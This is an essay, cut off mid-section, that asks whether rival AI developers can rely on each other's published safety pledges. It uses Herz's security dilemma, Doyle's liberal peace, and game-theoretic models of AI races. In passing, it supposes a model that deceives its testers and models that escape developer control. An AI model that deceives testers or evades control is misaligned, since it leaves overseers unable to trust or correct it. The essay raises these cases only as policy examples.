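# Can rival AI developers rely on each other's published safety pledges? Herz's security dilemma and Doyle's account of idealism

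## Herz, Doyle and what a safety pledge is

A safety pledge is an AI developer's published statement of what it will or will not do for safety, alone or with others. Pledges typically concern when the developer will test a new model, withhold one from the public, or slow its work. Most come from frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies compete for customers, investors, researchers and computing power, and safety work takes time, so a careful developer may lose the market to a less careful one. Developers can be careful with less risk of this if they can rely on each other's pledges.

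Scholars of international relations have long studied a similar problem among states. Governments also issue reassuring statements to their rivals, and usually no court can hold them to what they said. Realists doubt that such statements are a safe basis for policy. They usually begin from the security dilemma, a term the political scientist John Herz introduced in 1950.

### The security dilemma

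Herz set out the dilemma at the start of *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, a 1950 article in *World Politics*. He began with groups that deal with one another constantly but have no higher organisation over them. He called such a society anarchic. Anarchy here means that no authority above the parties can enforce their promises. An anarchic world need not be disorderly and may be quiet for long periods.

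Each group in such a world has reason to fear that another will attack, dominate or destroy it. It has nobody to call on, so it must protect itself, a condition that later theorists named self-help. Protection requires power, so the group acquires more. Its neighbours can see the power but not what it is for, so they feel less secure and, as Herz put it, have to "prepare for the worst". Their preparations alarm the first group, and it arms again. Herz called this a "vicious circle of security and power accumulation".

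Even if two states want only to be left alone, and each would disarm if it could be sure of the other, they will still arm. In his study *John H. Herz*, Stirk (2005) stresses that the fear in Herz's account comes from uncertainty about what the other side intends, not from a universal wish to dominate. Herz repeatedly used this point to distinguish his realism from that of Hans Morgenthau, the best-known realist of his generation.

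Certainty about each other's intentions would therefore end the dilemma. States that knew each other to be peaceful could disarm, while states that knew each other to be predatory would arm without hesitation, though they would still be in danger. Stirk uses the second case against the contemporary realist John Mearsheimer, who reads Herz as implying that states survive best by gaining power at the expense of others. Following the political scientist Glenn Snyder, Stirk replies that if every state is aggressive and correctly believes the others are too, it is hard to see where the dilemma lies.

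Governments in a security dilemma can't easily reassure each other by saying they mean no harm, because a government planning an attack has every reason to say the same thing. Herz, a German Jew who left Germany in the 1930s, knew this from studying the Nazis closely. His first book, which he published under a pseudonym to protect his family in Germany, examined Nazi doctrines of international law. Stirk recounts that Herz noted in it the contrast between *Mein Kampf* and the peace speeches Hitler gave as chancellor after 1933. Nazi Germany was not a case of the security dilemma, because its aims really were aggressive. But Hitler's speeches help explain why sincere governments have trouble being believed, since a peaceful chancellor would have used much the same words.

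Herz did not conclude from the dilemma that cooperation is hopeless. He called his position "realist liberalism". He thought the dilemma would persist and that any plan for peace had to take it into account, but he still explicitly chose liberal values. *Political Realism and Political Idealism* (1951), which contains a longer version of the 1950 article as a chapter, leaves room for collective security, an arrangement in which all states undertake to act together against any state that attacks another. As part of this scheme, according to Stirk, Herz wanted states to recognise each other's legal right to exist and to agree on a legal definition of aggression, so that everyone would know when a violation had occurred. He had also remarked in 1939 on how faithfully states had kept their treaties over the course of history.

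But Herz thought collective security would work only if it covered the whole world, violations were rare, and states saw that distant conflicts were their business too. He thought sanctions against Italy in the 1930s could have succeeded, and he blamed their failure mainly on governments that did not see how close the danger was. Where the conditions were not met, he expected collective security to exist in form only. He warned in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* that it could become "mere ideology and subterfuge", a way of giving rival blocs a legal appearance.

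Herz was equally sceptical of simple ways out of the nuclear standoff. In a 1962 essay he compared both believers in mutual deterrence and believers in unilateral disarmament to eighteenth-century optimists. The first group relied entirely on rational behaviour, and the second relied on "fair play" from the other side. Herz himself appealed to interests, above all every party's interest in the survival of the species, and denied that his universalism rested on unselfish moral principle. *John H. Herz and the Resurrection of Classical Realism* (2008) places him even further from the usual picture of a realist, finding a liberal concern with order, progress and justice beneath his realist posture.

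### The contrast credited to Doyle

The opposite position is called idealism. An online encyclopedia article on idealism attributes a summary of the contrast to Michael Doyle, an American political scientist known for his explanation of why liberal states do not fight one another, but gives no citation. According to this summary, idealists believe that states can rely on other nations' stated good intentions, while realists hold that in the long run those intentions are subject to the security dilemma that Herz described.

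The statement is not in *Liberalism and World Politics* (Doyle 1986), one of Doyle's two best-known articles on the subject, and Herz is not in that article's reference list. In the other, *Kant, Liberal Legacies, and Foreign Affairs* (Doyle 1983), the statement does not appear where Doyle sets out the realist model and then Kant's theory of peace. That article does explain the security dilemma, but it cites Robert Jervis's 1978 work on the dilemma, not Herz. Both articles contrast realism with liberalism, and neither uses "idealism" as the name of a position. The remaining candidate is *Ways of War and Peace* (1997), Doyle's long survey of realist, liberal and socialist thought. Without a page reference to that book or another work, the attribution is unconfirmed, and the sentence is best read as somebody's paraphrase.

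The closest passage in the two articles is Doyle's claim that liberal states give one another a "presumption of amity" and treat nonliberal states with a "presumption of enmity". He adds that either presumption may be accurate and that either may also confirm itself. A state earns the presumption of amity by governing with its citizens' consent and in public view, not by describing its own intentions. Italy, a liberal state, had a treaty of alliance with Germany and Austria before the First World War. In 1914 and 1915 it chose not to honour the treaty, and it then joined Britain and France, which were also liberal states. Doyle offers the case as evidence of the special peace among liberal states, but it also shows a liberal state breaking a signed promise, which Germany and Austria would have been wrong to rely on.

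Doyle also says that liberalism is neither inherently "peace-loving" nor consistently peaceful in intent. His account therefore gives only limited support to the argument that stated intentions deserve trust.

Herz used the word idealism in yet another sense, for political thought that fails to recognise the limits set by security and power, or that expects people to outgrow them. His examples included the French revolutionaries, who imagined a final war of liberation and ended, in Stirk's summary, in nationalist power politics. Idealists of this kind overlook the security dilemma. That is a different mistake from believing what other governments say, as the idealist in the encyclopedia article does, and believing them may not be a mistake at all.

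The contrast is still useful, whoever first drew it, because it gives two opposite answers to the question of whether AI developers can rely on each other's pledges. On the realist view, developers cannot rely on a rival's reassuring statements where nobody enforces them, while on the idealist view they can rely on a rival's stated good intentions. Neither Herz nor Doyle held such a pure form of the view associated with him.

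### Three kinds of safety pledge

Herz described the dilemma as facing "men, or groups, or their leaders", so nothing in his statement confines it to states. Whether it fits companies depends on what they have promised and how much a broken promise would harm their rivals.

The most common pledge is the frontier safety framework, a document in which a developer says which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. An early example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. Other pledges are joint accords. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. Developers may also promise to slow down. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start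 assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. In 2026, developers made further pledges to slow down.

Suppose one developer promises in its framework to test for three months before any release that might be dangerous, and a competitor adopts the same delay because it believes the promise. If the first developer then skips the tests, it reaches the market three months earlier, and the competitor loses customers and perhaps investors. A breach of a joint accord does the same damage to every signatory that kept its word, and companies that never signed gain on all of them. Breaking a promise to slow down probably does the most damage. The competitor has then given up development time as well as an earlier release, and the gap may keep widening if the leading developer can use its better models to build the next ones.

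Besides losing market position, the competitor faces the danger of an accident. A model that a developer trains or releases without the promised safeguards might escape the developer's control or help somebody build a weapon. The harm would fall on the public, on the developer that broke its word and on the competitor that kept its own, whether or not the competitor had believed the pledge. But a competitor that believed it also gave up part of its market position to make AI development safer, and gained only the part of that safety that depended on its own conduct.

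A state's promise not to attack differs from a developer's safety pledge. A state that wrongly believes such a promise can lose territory or its independence to the attacker, while most companies could recover from losing a year to a rival. That would not be true if the first developer to build far more capable AI gained a lead that nobody could close, since the loser would then be in about the same position as a conquered state. The larger difference is that a developer that breaks its pledge does not want an accident. It accepts the risk to gain a lead, and it would suffer from an accident along with everyone else, so AI developers have something like the common interest in survival to which Herz appealed.

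Two of the games that Doyle uses to explain realism help separate these losses. In the security dilemma, a variant of the prisoner's dilemma, every state would like to spend less on arms but thinks being caught unarmed is worse than paying for them. They all arm, and all end up worse off. In Rousseau's stag dilemma, several parties could obtain a large common good by cooperating, and each one's share would be worth more than anything it could get alone. Cooperation fails only because nobody can count on the others to stay. A developer that mainly fears losing the market is in something close to the first game, where it does better by cheating even if its rival is honest. A developer that mainly fears a catastrophe is closer to the second, where it would gladly keep its word if it expected others to keep theirs. Much of the disagreement over safety pledges is about which fear is greater, and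 the answer may differ between companies.

Anarchy also describes companies imperfectly, because they are subject to governments, and courts enforce their contracts with one another. But a safety pledge is not ordinarily a contract with competitors, and a company cannot normally sue a rival for shortening its tests, so the pledge may have no enforcer. Developers in the United States and China are closer to the condition Herz had in mind, because no authority stands above both governments.

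### Endorsement, imitation and reliance

A developer relies on a rival's safety pledge when it makes a sacrifice that would be a mistake if the rival broke the pledge. Competitors may also respond to a pledge in ways that look like trust but are not.

Endorsement fails on the first half, because an executive who praises a rival's framework gives up nothing and will have little to regret if the rival later abandons it. Public praise may even help a company that does not intend to change its own plans.

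Imitation is harder to classify, because a company that copies a framework has to write the document, pay for the tests and perhaps delay a product. But large customers may ask for a framework, regulators may look favorably on one, and safety-minded staff may insist on one. If these reasons are sufficient, the company made no mistake in copying a rival's framework, even if the rival never ran a single test. Frameworks could therefore spread through the industry without any developer trusting another.

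A company clearly relies on a rival's pledge when it is ready to begin a large training run but postpones it because the rival has promised to postpone its own. If the rival secretly goes ahead, the company has lost months and would have been better off starting.

Several cases are borderline. A company that holds back a model because its own tests found the model dangerous gives something up, but it isn't relying on its rival, because holding back would be the right decision whatever the rival did. A company that says it will slow down if others do is making a further pledge, and it relies on another company's word only once it slows down because of that word. If it waits until inspectors have confirmed that the rival has slowed, it is relying far more on the inspectors than on the pledge. Reliance also comes in degrees. A developer that delays one product but keeps its researchers at work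 and its chips on order risks only a little on its rival's honesty. The amount it would lose if the rival broke the pledge is a fair measure of how much it is relying on that pledge.

Outsiders can seldom see a company's motives, so they have to infer them from what it does. There is good evidence that a company relies on a rival's pledge if it gives up something definite, such as a release date or a training run, names the pledge as its reason, and changes course when the rival breaks it. A delay that the company explains by its own test results is weak evidence of reliance.

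The lack of such evidence is also hard to interpret. A framework describes what one developer will do about its own models, and competitors may have no reason to sacrifice anything in response. If none of them acts on it, they could distrust it, or they could simply have had no occasion to rely on it. Responses to a promise to slow down if others do the same are easier to interpret, because each competitor has to decide whether to risk some of its own progress by relying on the promise.

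## The realist case: why a rival's assurances cannot be relied on

Realists would advise a developer against relying on its rivals' safety pledges. The developer cannot see what its rivals intend, and their intentions may change after it has acted on them. No authority will make them keep their word, and if the developer is wrong to trust them, it may never recover.

### Private plans and changing minds

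The political scientist Sebastian Rosato (2015) argues in *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* that Washington and Beijing can do or say little to persuade each other that their intentions are peaceful and will remain so. By a great power's intentions he means its plans to threaten or use force. Only a handful of people know these plans, even in a democracy, and they can lie about them if pressed. A peaceful state may also mislead its rivals, because looking aggressive can deter them.

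A developer's plans are just as private. Its rivals can see the products it sells, but not the models it is still training or uses only internally. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), an economic model of competing AI firms, assumes that a firm's new capabilities become visible to its rivals, and start to earn money, only after a delay. Developers also have reasons to mislead. A developer gains if its rivals slow down, so it may want to look more cautious than it is, though it may want to look less cautious when it is raising money.

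Rosato rejects many scholars' reply that states can infer each other's intentions from character and conduct. He argues that a state's goals reveal little about its plans, because a state that wants only security may seek it by eliminating its rivals. Similarly, an AI developer that sincerely cares about safety may race to build powerful AI because it thinks the technology would be safer in its own hands than in anyone else's. Rivals who judged its values correctly could therefore still be wrong to expect restraint.

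Some of Rosato's evidence is weaker. He cites the First World War, as a case of Germany fighting four other liberal great powers, to show that shared ideology does not create trust. Doyle draws the opposite lesson from the same war, so the example supports Rosato only if Imperial Germany counts as liberal. Rosato also writes that the major security institutions, including the League of Nations, allowed no penalties against states that broke the rules, but the League imposed sanctions on Italy in the 1930s.

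Even if a developer reads a rival's intentions correctly, those intentions may change. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, observes that leaders who are committed to peace cannot bind themselves or their successors to it. They may change their minds or lose office, and new dangers and opportunities may arise. A developer may likewise replace its chief executive or take on investors who want faster growth. A rival's breakthrough probably puts the most pressure on a pledge. A company that promises three months of testing while it is comfortably ahead may be sincere and still drop the tests when a competitor catches up. Some developers allow for this in the pledge itself, with a clause that releases them if rivals act differently.

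The lack of an enforcer matters even to companies that want the same thing. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would also prefer that, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Each had just heard a rival publicly say he would like to slow down, and Amodei evidently did not think this was enough to act on.

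The lack of an enforcer matters more when misplaced trust would do more harm. Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited is the strongest driver of the security dilemma. In Rousseau's stag hunt, a man who will starve if he does not eat today is likely to leave his post and chase a rabbit, even if he prefers venison and has great trust in his companions. A party that can survive being cheated can wait and see what the other does. When American officials debated whether to rush the development of the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union gained a lead, while supporters thought catastrophe would then be almost certain. A developer that expects to recover from a lost year is in the position the opponents described. Its trust threshold (the lowest probability of a rival keeping its word at which restraint is the better choice) is therefore lower.

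### Whether states must assume the worst

John Mearsheimer builds his theory on uncertainty about intentions. In an interview for *Conversations in International Relations*, he contrasts his view with that of Kenneth Waltz, the founder of structural realism, who held that anarchy and the wish to survive are enough to make states compete for security. Mearsheimer thinks one must also assume that states can never be certain of each other's intentions.

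This assumption doesn't settle what an uncertain state should do. In *Fear in International Politics*, Tang identifies only two basic positions. Offensive realists such as Mearsheimer hold that states should assume the worst, and scholars of other schools disagree. Tang's main point is that neither position follows from the field's other assumptions, so each school has to assume its own. A developer could therefore agree with everything Rosato writes about private plans and still decline to treat every rival as a cheat.

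In a reply to an article by Rosato, Glaser, Kydd and colleagues argued in *Correspondence* (2015) that great powers can often judge each other's intentions. Historical cases support both sides. Jervis recounts that after Hitler's rise, Britain and France welcomed each other's rearmament because each correctly judged that the other was no threat. In the same years, many in Britain believed that Hitler wanted only to settle limited grievances, and Jervis thinks the policy they based on this belief helped destroy Europe. Yoder and Haynes (2020) call the wider dispute over the severity and frequency of the security dilemma one of the most intractable in international relations.

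Psychological research may also give the pessimists some support. *Price of Peace* (2020), a study of how people respond to reassuring acts by a foreign rival, found that those who needed reassurance least were the most likely to change their minds. A conciliatory gesture may therefore fail to persuade the suspicious people who most need reassurance.

The critics still have the stronger argument about certainty. One party can cooperate with another without being certain of its intentions, as long as the other will probably keep its word and a betrayal would be bearable. Realists who accept this have to explain when assurances are too weak to act on, rather than claim that they always are.

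### Jervis's two conditions

Jervis gives the most useful realist answer to that question. He argues that under anarchy the security dilemma can be severe or almost absent, depending mostly on two conditions.

One is whether attack has the advantage over defence, meaning that it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to protect one's own. When it does, waiting is dangerous, and even a peaceful state may strike first. When defence has the advantage, a state can respond slowly and with fewer arms than its opponent. Beliefs about which side has the advantage matter as much as the facts. In 1914 most European leaders expected a short war that whoever moved first would win, and they acted on that belief before trenches and machine guns proved it wrong.

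The other condition is whether a state's means of defence differ from its means of attack. Forts can't be used to invade, while heavy mobile artillery is particularly useful for breaking through them. If the two are distinct, peaceful states can recognise each other by what they buy, and they get some warning when a neighbour starts buying weapons of attack. The naval agreements of the 1920s came close to this. Japan accepted a fleet three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands, so for a time each could defend itself but could not easily attack the other.

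Jervis calls the situation doubly dangerous when attack has the advantage and states cannot tell offensive postures from defensive ones. If defence has the advantage but the postures still look alike, the dilemma remains, though peaceful states can often live with it. He thinks most periods of history were like this. If the postures look different but attack has the advantage, states can avoid alarming each other but must watch for aggressors. States are safest when defence has the advantage and the postures look different.

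For AI developers, the gain from being first corresponds to the advantage of attack, because a rival's secret sprint is most dangerous if nobody can close the resulting lead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives several reasons to doubt that a lead would be decisive. Spies might steal the leading model, and even lesser operations could take away much of the leader's advantage. The leader also benefits only if it keeps control of its own AI, and racing makes a loss of control more likely. In the paper's revised payoff table, a party that races alone gets 3 units, the same as if neither raced, while its opponent gets nothing. With those payoffs, neither party has a reason to start a race, but each has a strong reason not to be left behind in one. The paper concedes that these reasons for doubt are not conclusive, since developers may learn to prevent theft.

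Governments and companies may race anyway if they believe that being first is decisive, as the generals of 1914 did. *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that the United States is not in a race with China and that such a race would not be worth running, but it also points out that the White House titled its AI Action Plan "Winning the Race". If the paper is right but few decision makers agree with it, developers will behave much as they would in a real race.

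Distinguishing defensive from offensive means is even harder. Some safety work is defensive, like a fort. For example, testing whether a model could help somebody build a weapon does not make the model more capable. But much of the work on controlling models also improves them as products, because a model that reliably follows instructions is easier to supervise and to sell. A rival that sees a developer hire researchers and buy chips for this work can't tell which benefit the developer wants.

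Even purely protective measures can support an advance. Jervis quotes the German foreign minister as saying in 1936 that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of Central Europe would realise that France could no longer enter German territory, and would change their policies. Better containment might similarly allow a developer to train models it would otherwise consider too dangerous, so its rivals might respond to its safety programme by speeding up.

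This condition is probably unfavourable in AI development, because so much safety work has a second use. Whether the dilemma is manageable or Jervis's worst case therefore depends on the gain from being first, and developers disagree about how large that gain is.

### How a race erodes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this reasoning into a simple mathematical model. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Its score is c − s, so every precaution slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

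Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. A team with zero enmity does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Companies can have high enmity in this sense without hating each other, because the prospect of losing the market would have the same effect. μ measures how much skill matters. When it is small, teams differ little in capability, and skimping on safety is the easiest way to win.

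Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to it, so its expected gain is εse/μ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut only makes its own AI more dangerous, an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is above 1, the teams take every precaution.

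With two teams, full enmity and μ equal to 1, each team takes half the possible precautions, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. Halving the enmity lowers the chance to zero for two teams and to 60% for five.

The model has no stage at which teams make promises, but its payoffs can be used to judge whether a promise would be reliable. If two bitter rivals both took every precaution, each could expect a payoff of 0.5. A team that was certain its rival would do so could raise its own payoff to about 0.54 by cutting its safety to 0.82, and the rival's payoff would fall to 0.33. Believing the promise does not remove the incentive to cheat, which disappears only when μ is at least as large as en. In this version of the model, a promise of complete safety is therefore unsafe to rely on below that threshold and unnecessary at or above it, where every team takes full precautions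 anyway.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that more information about capabilities can raise the risk of disaster. If every team knows its own capability but not its rivals', a weak team will give up safety for speed. If all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but it keeps only as much safety as its lead allows, which is very little when the second team is close behind. With two teams, full enmity and μ equal to 2, the chance of disaster is zero if the teams know nothing about capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and about 42% if all capabilities are public.

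One problem with safety pledges is that a developer that publishes its test results to show it is keeping its word may also reveal how close it is to the leader. But secrecy can make the trust needed for an agreement harder to build, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge.

Some of these results are more robust than others. In the model, total ignorance is always safest, but public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and skill matters little. Adding teams raises the danger if teams know nobody's capability, including their own, or everybody's. If each team knows only its own capability and skill matters enough, adding teams lowers the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats many others. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, agrees that labs race harder when there are more of them, provided the total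 danger at a given pace does not depend on the number of labs.

Gan's model predicts that if every lab published its findings at once, all of them would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. This does not contradict *Racing to the Precipice*, in which teams learn only how strong their rivals are. Gan's labs receive each other's discoveries, so none can get ahead.

The 2013 model's results all depend on the assumption that precautions slow development. If some safety work also makes AI systems more capable, as seems likely, developers will do that work for their own benefit, and the race will reduce only the rest. The model also assumes that there is a single finish line, that teams know exactly how much danger they are creating, and that they all choose their level of safety once, at the same time, so no team can see a rival slow down and respond.

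Fudenberg and Koh make this last criticism and build a model in which firms can respond. Two firms advance until each decides to stop for good, and the danger depends on how far the leading firm has advanced. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop at the point where the risk of disaster outweighs the extra profit from advancing. If they learn of a stop too slowly, both may keep advancing until disaster strikes. The firm that stops first loses ground to its rival and remains exposed to the danger until the rival notices and stops too.

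They then suppose that a firm is unsure whether its rival is rational or will never stop. When the firm has little trust that its rival is rational, both race to disaster in every equilibrium, even if each would gladly have stopped if the other did too. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, discussed the paper in his newsletter Import AI (2026) and took from it the maxim "trust, but verify".

Restraint by one lab alone does little to slow the race in Gan's model either, because the others still gain as much as before from speeding up. Each lab gets the reward for arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger it adds. The most dangerous period of development lasts 18 months when three labs race, compared with 69 months under a common rule.

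### When a true warning looks like a trick

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, explains why AI developers may not listen to a rival's warning that the next generation of models will be dangerous. A developer whose tests show this might hope to escape the race by sharing the results, since its rivals face the same danger and should want to know.

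In the model, two labs each have a private system for detecting danger. Each decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. Suppose one lab finds signs that its newest AI model deceives its testers, and tells its rival. The rival would lose months by acting on the warning, and the first lab would gain from the delay if it quietly carried on. A lab that had found nothing might therefore send the same warning, so the rival has reason to doubt it. Herz's peaceful chancellor had the same problem when he offered reassurance.

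In the model, labs that fear losing their place in the race may set the level of risk at which they would act so high that even compelling evidence does not reach it. The paper calls this a hysteresis trap, hysteresis being the tendency of a system to stay in its old state after conditions have changed. Labs may also share only their most alarming findings. They may do so sincerely, to make others take the danger seriously, but the selection gives rivals a reason to distrust everything they share. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence for itself, which is also when it needs the warning least. A lab far ahead of the others might therefore have the most difficulty convincing them of a danger it was the first to see.

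Even a warning that everybody believes may not slow the race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers a limited disaster that frightens all the competitors. In its model, coming second is worth almost nothing, so the pressure to deploy first remains. The disaster could even speed up the race if a competitor rates its own odds above its rival's. The paper predicts that a disaster would help only if it were severe enough to bring about new rules, such as liability for the harm a developer causes. That prediction depends on second place being worth so little. If the runner-up would keep a good business, a shared fright could do much more to slow the race.

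### What realists expect of rivals

If these arguments are right, developers will praise each other's safety pledges and copy the parts that require little sacrifice or benefit them directly, such as safety research that improves their products.

If realists are right, AI developers will not delay a training run or withhold a profitable model because a rival has promised to do the same. If they slow down at all, it will be for reasons that don't depend on the rival, such as a bad test result, a shortage of chips or a legal order. Companies will mostly promise to slow down only after another company does. Realists who follow Jervis would expect exceptions where a lost lead is easy to recover, and the fewest where developers believe that whoever finishes first will win everything.

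## The idealist case: why stated intentions can be relied on

In its simplest form, the realist argument applies equally to every rival, because nobody can force any of them to keep a promise. Idealists can answer that some rivals have domestic institutions that make it hard for their leaders to deceive outsiders or change course suddenly, so outsiders can safely believe what they say. Doyle's explanation of the peace among liberal states is the best-developed argument of this kind, although he was writing about war, not companies.

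### Why liberal states believe one another

Doyle looked at wars from 1790 onwards and found none between liberal states with secure constitutions, though such states had fought many wars against other states. In *Liberal internationalism*, he traces this peace to representative government, respect for law and rights, and trade, three sources he finds in Immanuel Kant's 1795 essay *Perpetual Peace*.

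Representative government makes leaders cautious. The citizens who would fight a war and pay for it have a say in whether to start it, so leaders must argue for war in public. An official who wants to act against liberal principles has reason to doubt that voters would accept it. Doyle adds that leaders regularly leave office, so personal quarrels between heads of government do not last.

Respect for law depends on what Kant called publicity: citizens and foreigners can see and discuss what a government does. Publicity makes it harder for officials to go against the principles they profess. It also lets one liberal state see that another governs by consent, and each successful dealing between them makes the next one easier.

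Trade gives both sides something to lose. Merchants and investors in each country lobby for settling disputes, and their ties are so varied that one quarrel rarely decides the whole relationship. Britain and the United States were almost constantly in conflict in the early nineteenth century, but after the Reform Act of 1832 made the British parliament more representative, they negotiated their disputes, even when the North's blockade of the South angered the British during the American Civil War.

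Doyle insists that the three sources work only together. Elections alone would make policy follow voters' wishes, and voters may want a profitable war. Moral principles alone cannot explain why liberal states keep the peace only with one another, since those principles apply to leaders everywhere.

Doyle also concluded that Jervis's two conditions could not explain the liberal peace. Military technology has favoured attack at some times and defence at others, but the peace among liberal states held throughout and never extended beyond them. He thinks the prisoner's dilemma does not account for who the players are. The prisoners are criminals who share nothing but a crime and have no reason to trust each other, and he expects twins would play differently.

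Doyle concedes that the record does not prove the peace statistically significant, because war between any two states in a given year is rare anyway. Staying at peace also does not show that states keep their other promises. A country may still break a trade agreement with a friendly one, and a safety pledge is in some ways closer to a trade agreement than to a promise not to invade.

An idealist who follows Doyle would trust institutions rather than words, so before believing a developer's pledge, they would ask who would notice if the developer broke it and what those people could do about it.

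Doyle (1983) argues in *Kant, Liberal Legacies, and Foreign Affairs, Part 2* that the same reasoning leads liberal states to presume that illiberal states are enemies. Liberal states assume that a government that coerces its own people will be aggressive abroad, so they treat its offers as traps. Americans suspected Soviet leaders of planning world domination when they refused to negotiate, and of a more cunning plan for it when they offered to. Doyle blames this suspicion for missed chances at arms control that would have served both sides.

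Some AI developers make a similar distinction. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Amodei recommends coordinating with authoritarian governments only as far as possible, and stresses how hard it is to verify their compliance. Idealists of Doyle's kind would therefore expect American developers to believe one another's pledges more readily than a Chinese developer's, even if the Chinese developer was just as sincere.

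### Whether AI companies have comparable institutions

In a liberal state, the people who choose the leaders also bear the burdens of a war. In an ordinary company, shareholders choose the directors, but most of the harm from an AI accident would fall on people who have no vote. A board that answers only to shareholders may therefore feel more pressure to break a costly safety pledge than to keep it.

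A public benefit corporation is a legal form meant to correct this. Its directors balance the public good against shareholders' interests, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted this form. The law professor Stavros Gadinis, quoted in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), illustrates the difference with Twitter. He says its directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing Elon Musk's very high offer in 2022, even if they had thought him the wrong person to police a public forum. Google had no such charter when it went public in 2004, and the motto in its prospectus, "Don't Be Evil", was not legally binding.

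But experts told Ortutay that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. The charter allows directors to keep a costly pledge, though it probably does little to make them do so.

Anthropic's founders have further protection from impatient investors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the seven co-founders have 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while a separate trust elects most of the board. This makes it hard for investors to force Anthropic to abandon a pledge, but also to hold the founders to one. Rivals would so be relying largely on the character of a few people, and Rosato considers character a poor guide to anyone's plans.

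The trust does have one power that bears directly on competition. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, if Anthropic decides to go ahead with a model partly because it adds little to existing risk, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report. Someone other than the managers therefore has to accept the excuse that competitors are just as dangerous.

None of these arrangements has faced a severe test. Anthropic only went public in November 2026, and Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, found that its filing listed $417 billion of future leases for computing power and infrastructure. A company with bills of that size will find it expensive to hold back a product. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expected Anthropic to spend its first years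 on the stock market asking investors for patience. Doyle's record also gives reason to be wary of new institutions. Peru and Ecuador, an apparent exception to the liberal peace, came into conflict within three years of each becoming liberal, and he suggests that liberal habits had not had time to take hold.

Amodei can point to decisions that probably cost his company money. In CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, an interview from early 2025, he said that just before ChatGPT appeared, Anthropic delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports Amodei's more recent statement that Anthropic held back another model, Mythos, for four months. These decisions are evidence of what the founders wanted, but rivals cannot learn from them whether the board or the charter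 would have stopped founders who wanted something else.

Employees are probably a stronger check, because they can see what a rival cannot. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI at the end of 2020 because, he says, they felt its leaders were not taking the dangers seriously. Losing their confidence hurt OpenAI badly, because they then founded one of its main competitors, though OpenAI went on building larger models without them. At Anthropic, staff can report possible violations of the safety framework anonymously, and Williams and Freund note that staff with regular clearance receive the company's risk reports without redactions. Managers who wanted to mislead the public would need many people to keep quiet. But some employees may do so because they own shares and could lose money if the company slows down.

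Reporters can make a company explain itself quickly. In October 2026, someone leaked to the press a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices, and within days the head of its federal affairs team answered critics in public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought the answer missed what was wrong with the draft. Reporters can press for an explanation, but they can't ensure that it is a good one. They also depend on leaks, and fewer people may know about a test that a developer quietly skips than about a document sent to Congress.

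Commercial ties, Doyle's other source of peace, also exist between AI rivals, as Google both competes with Anthropic and finances it. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares at the time of the IPO, and that Anthropic can still request another $10 billion in financing, subject to conditions. Such ties may make the two companies more willing to settle their disputes. But war stops trade between two countries, whereas skipping a safety test would not necessarily interrupt Google's financing of Anthropic. As a shareholder, Google may even profit if Anthropic releases a model early.

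The media scholar Dave Karpf doubts that any of this is enough. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he calls a race among a few companies for customers and investment a recipe for the worst outcomes, and points out that Anthropic is currently winning it. His criticism is strongest against boards and charters, which leave most decisions to the people running the race, and weaker against employees, whom every developer needs in order to compete.

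### The race to the top

Amodei's own theory, which he calls the race to the top, relies heavily on employees. It holds that competition can spread careful practices as well as undermine them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) stresses that he does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

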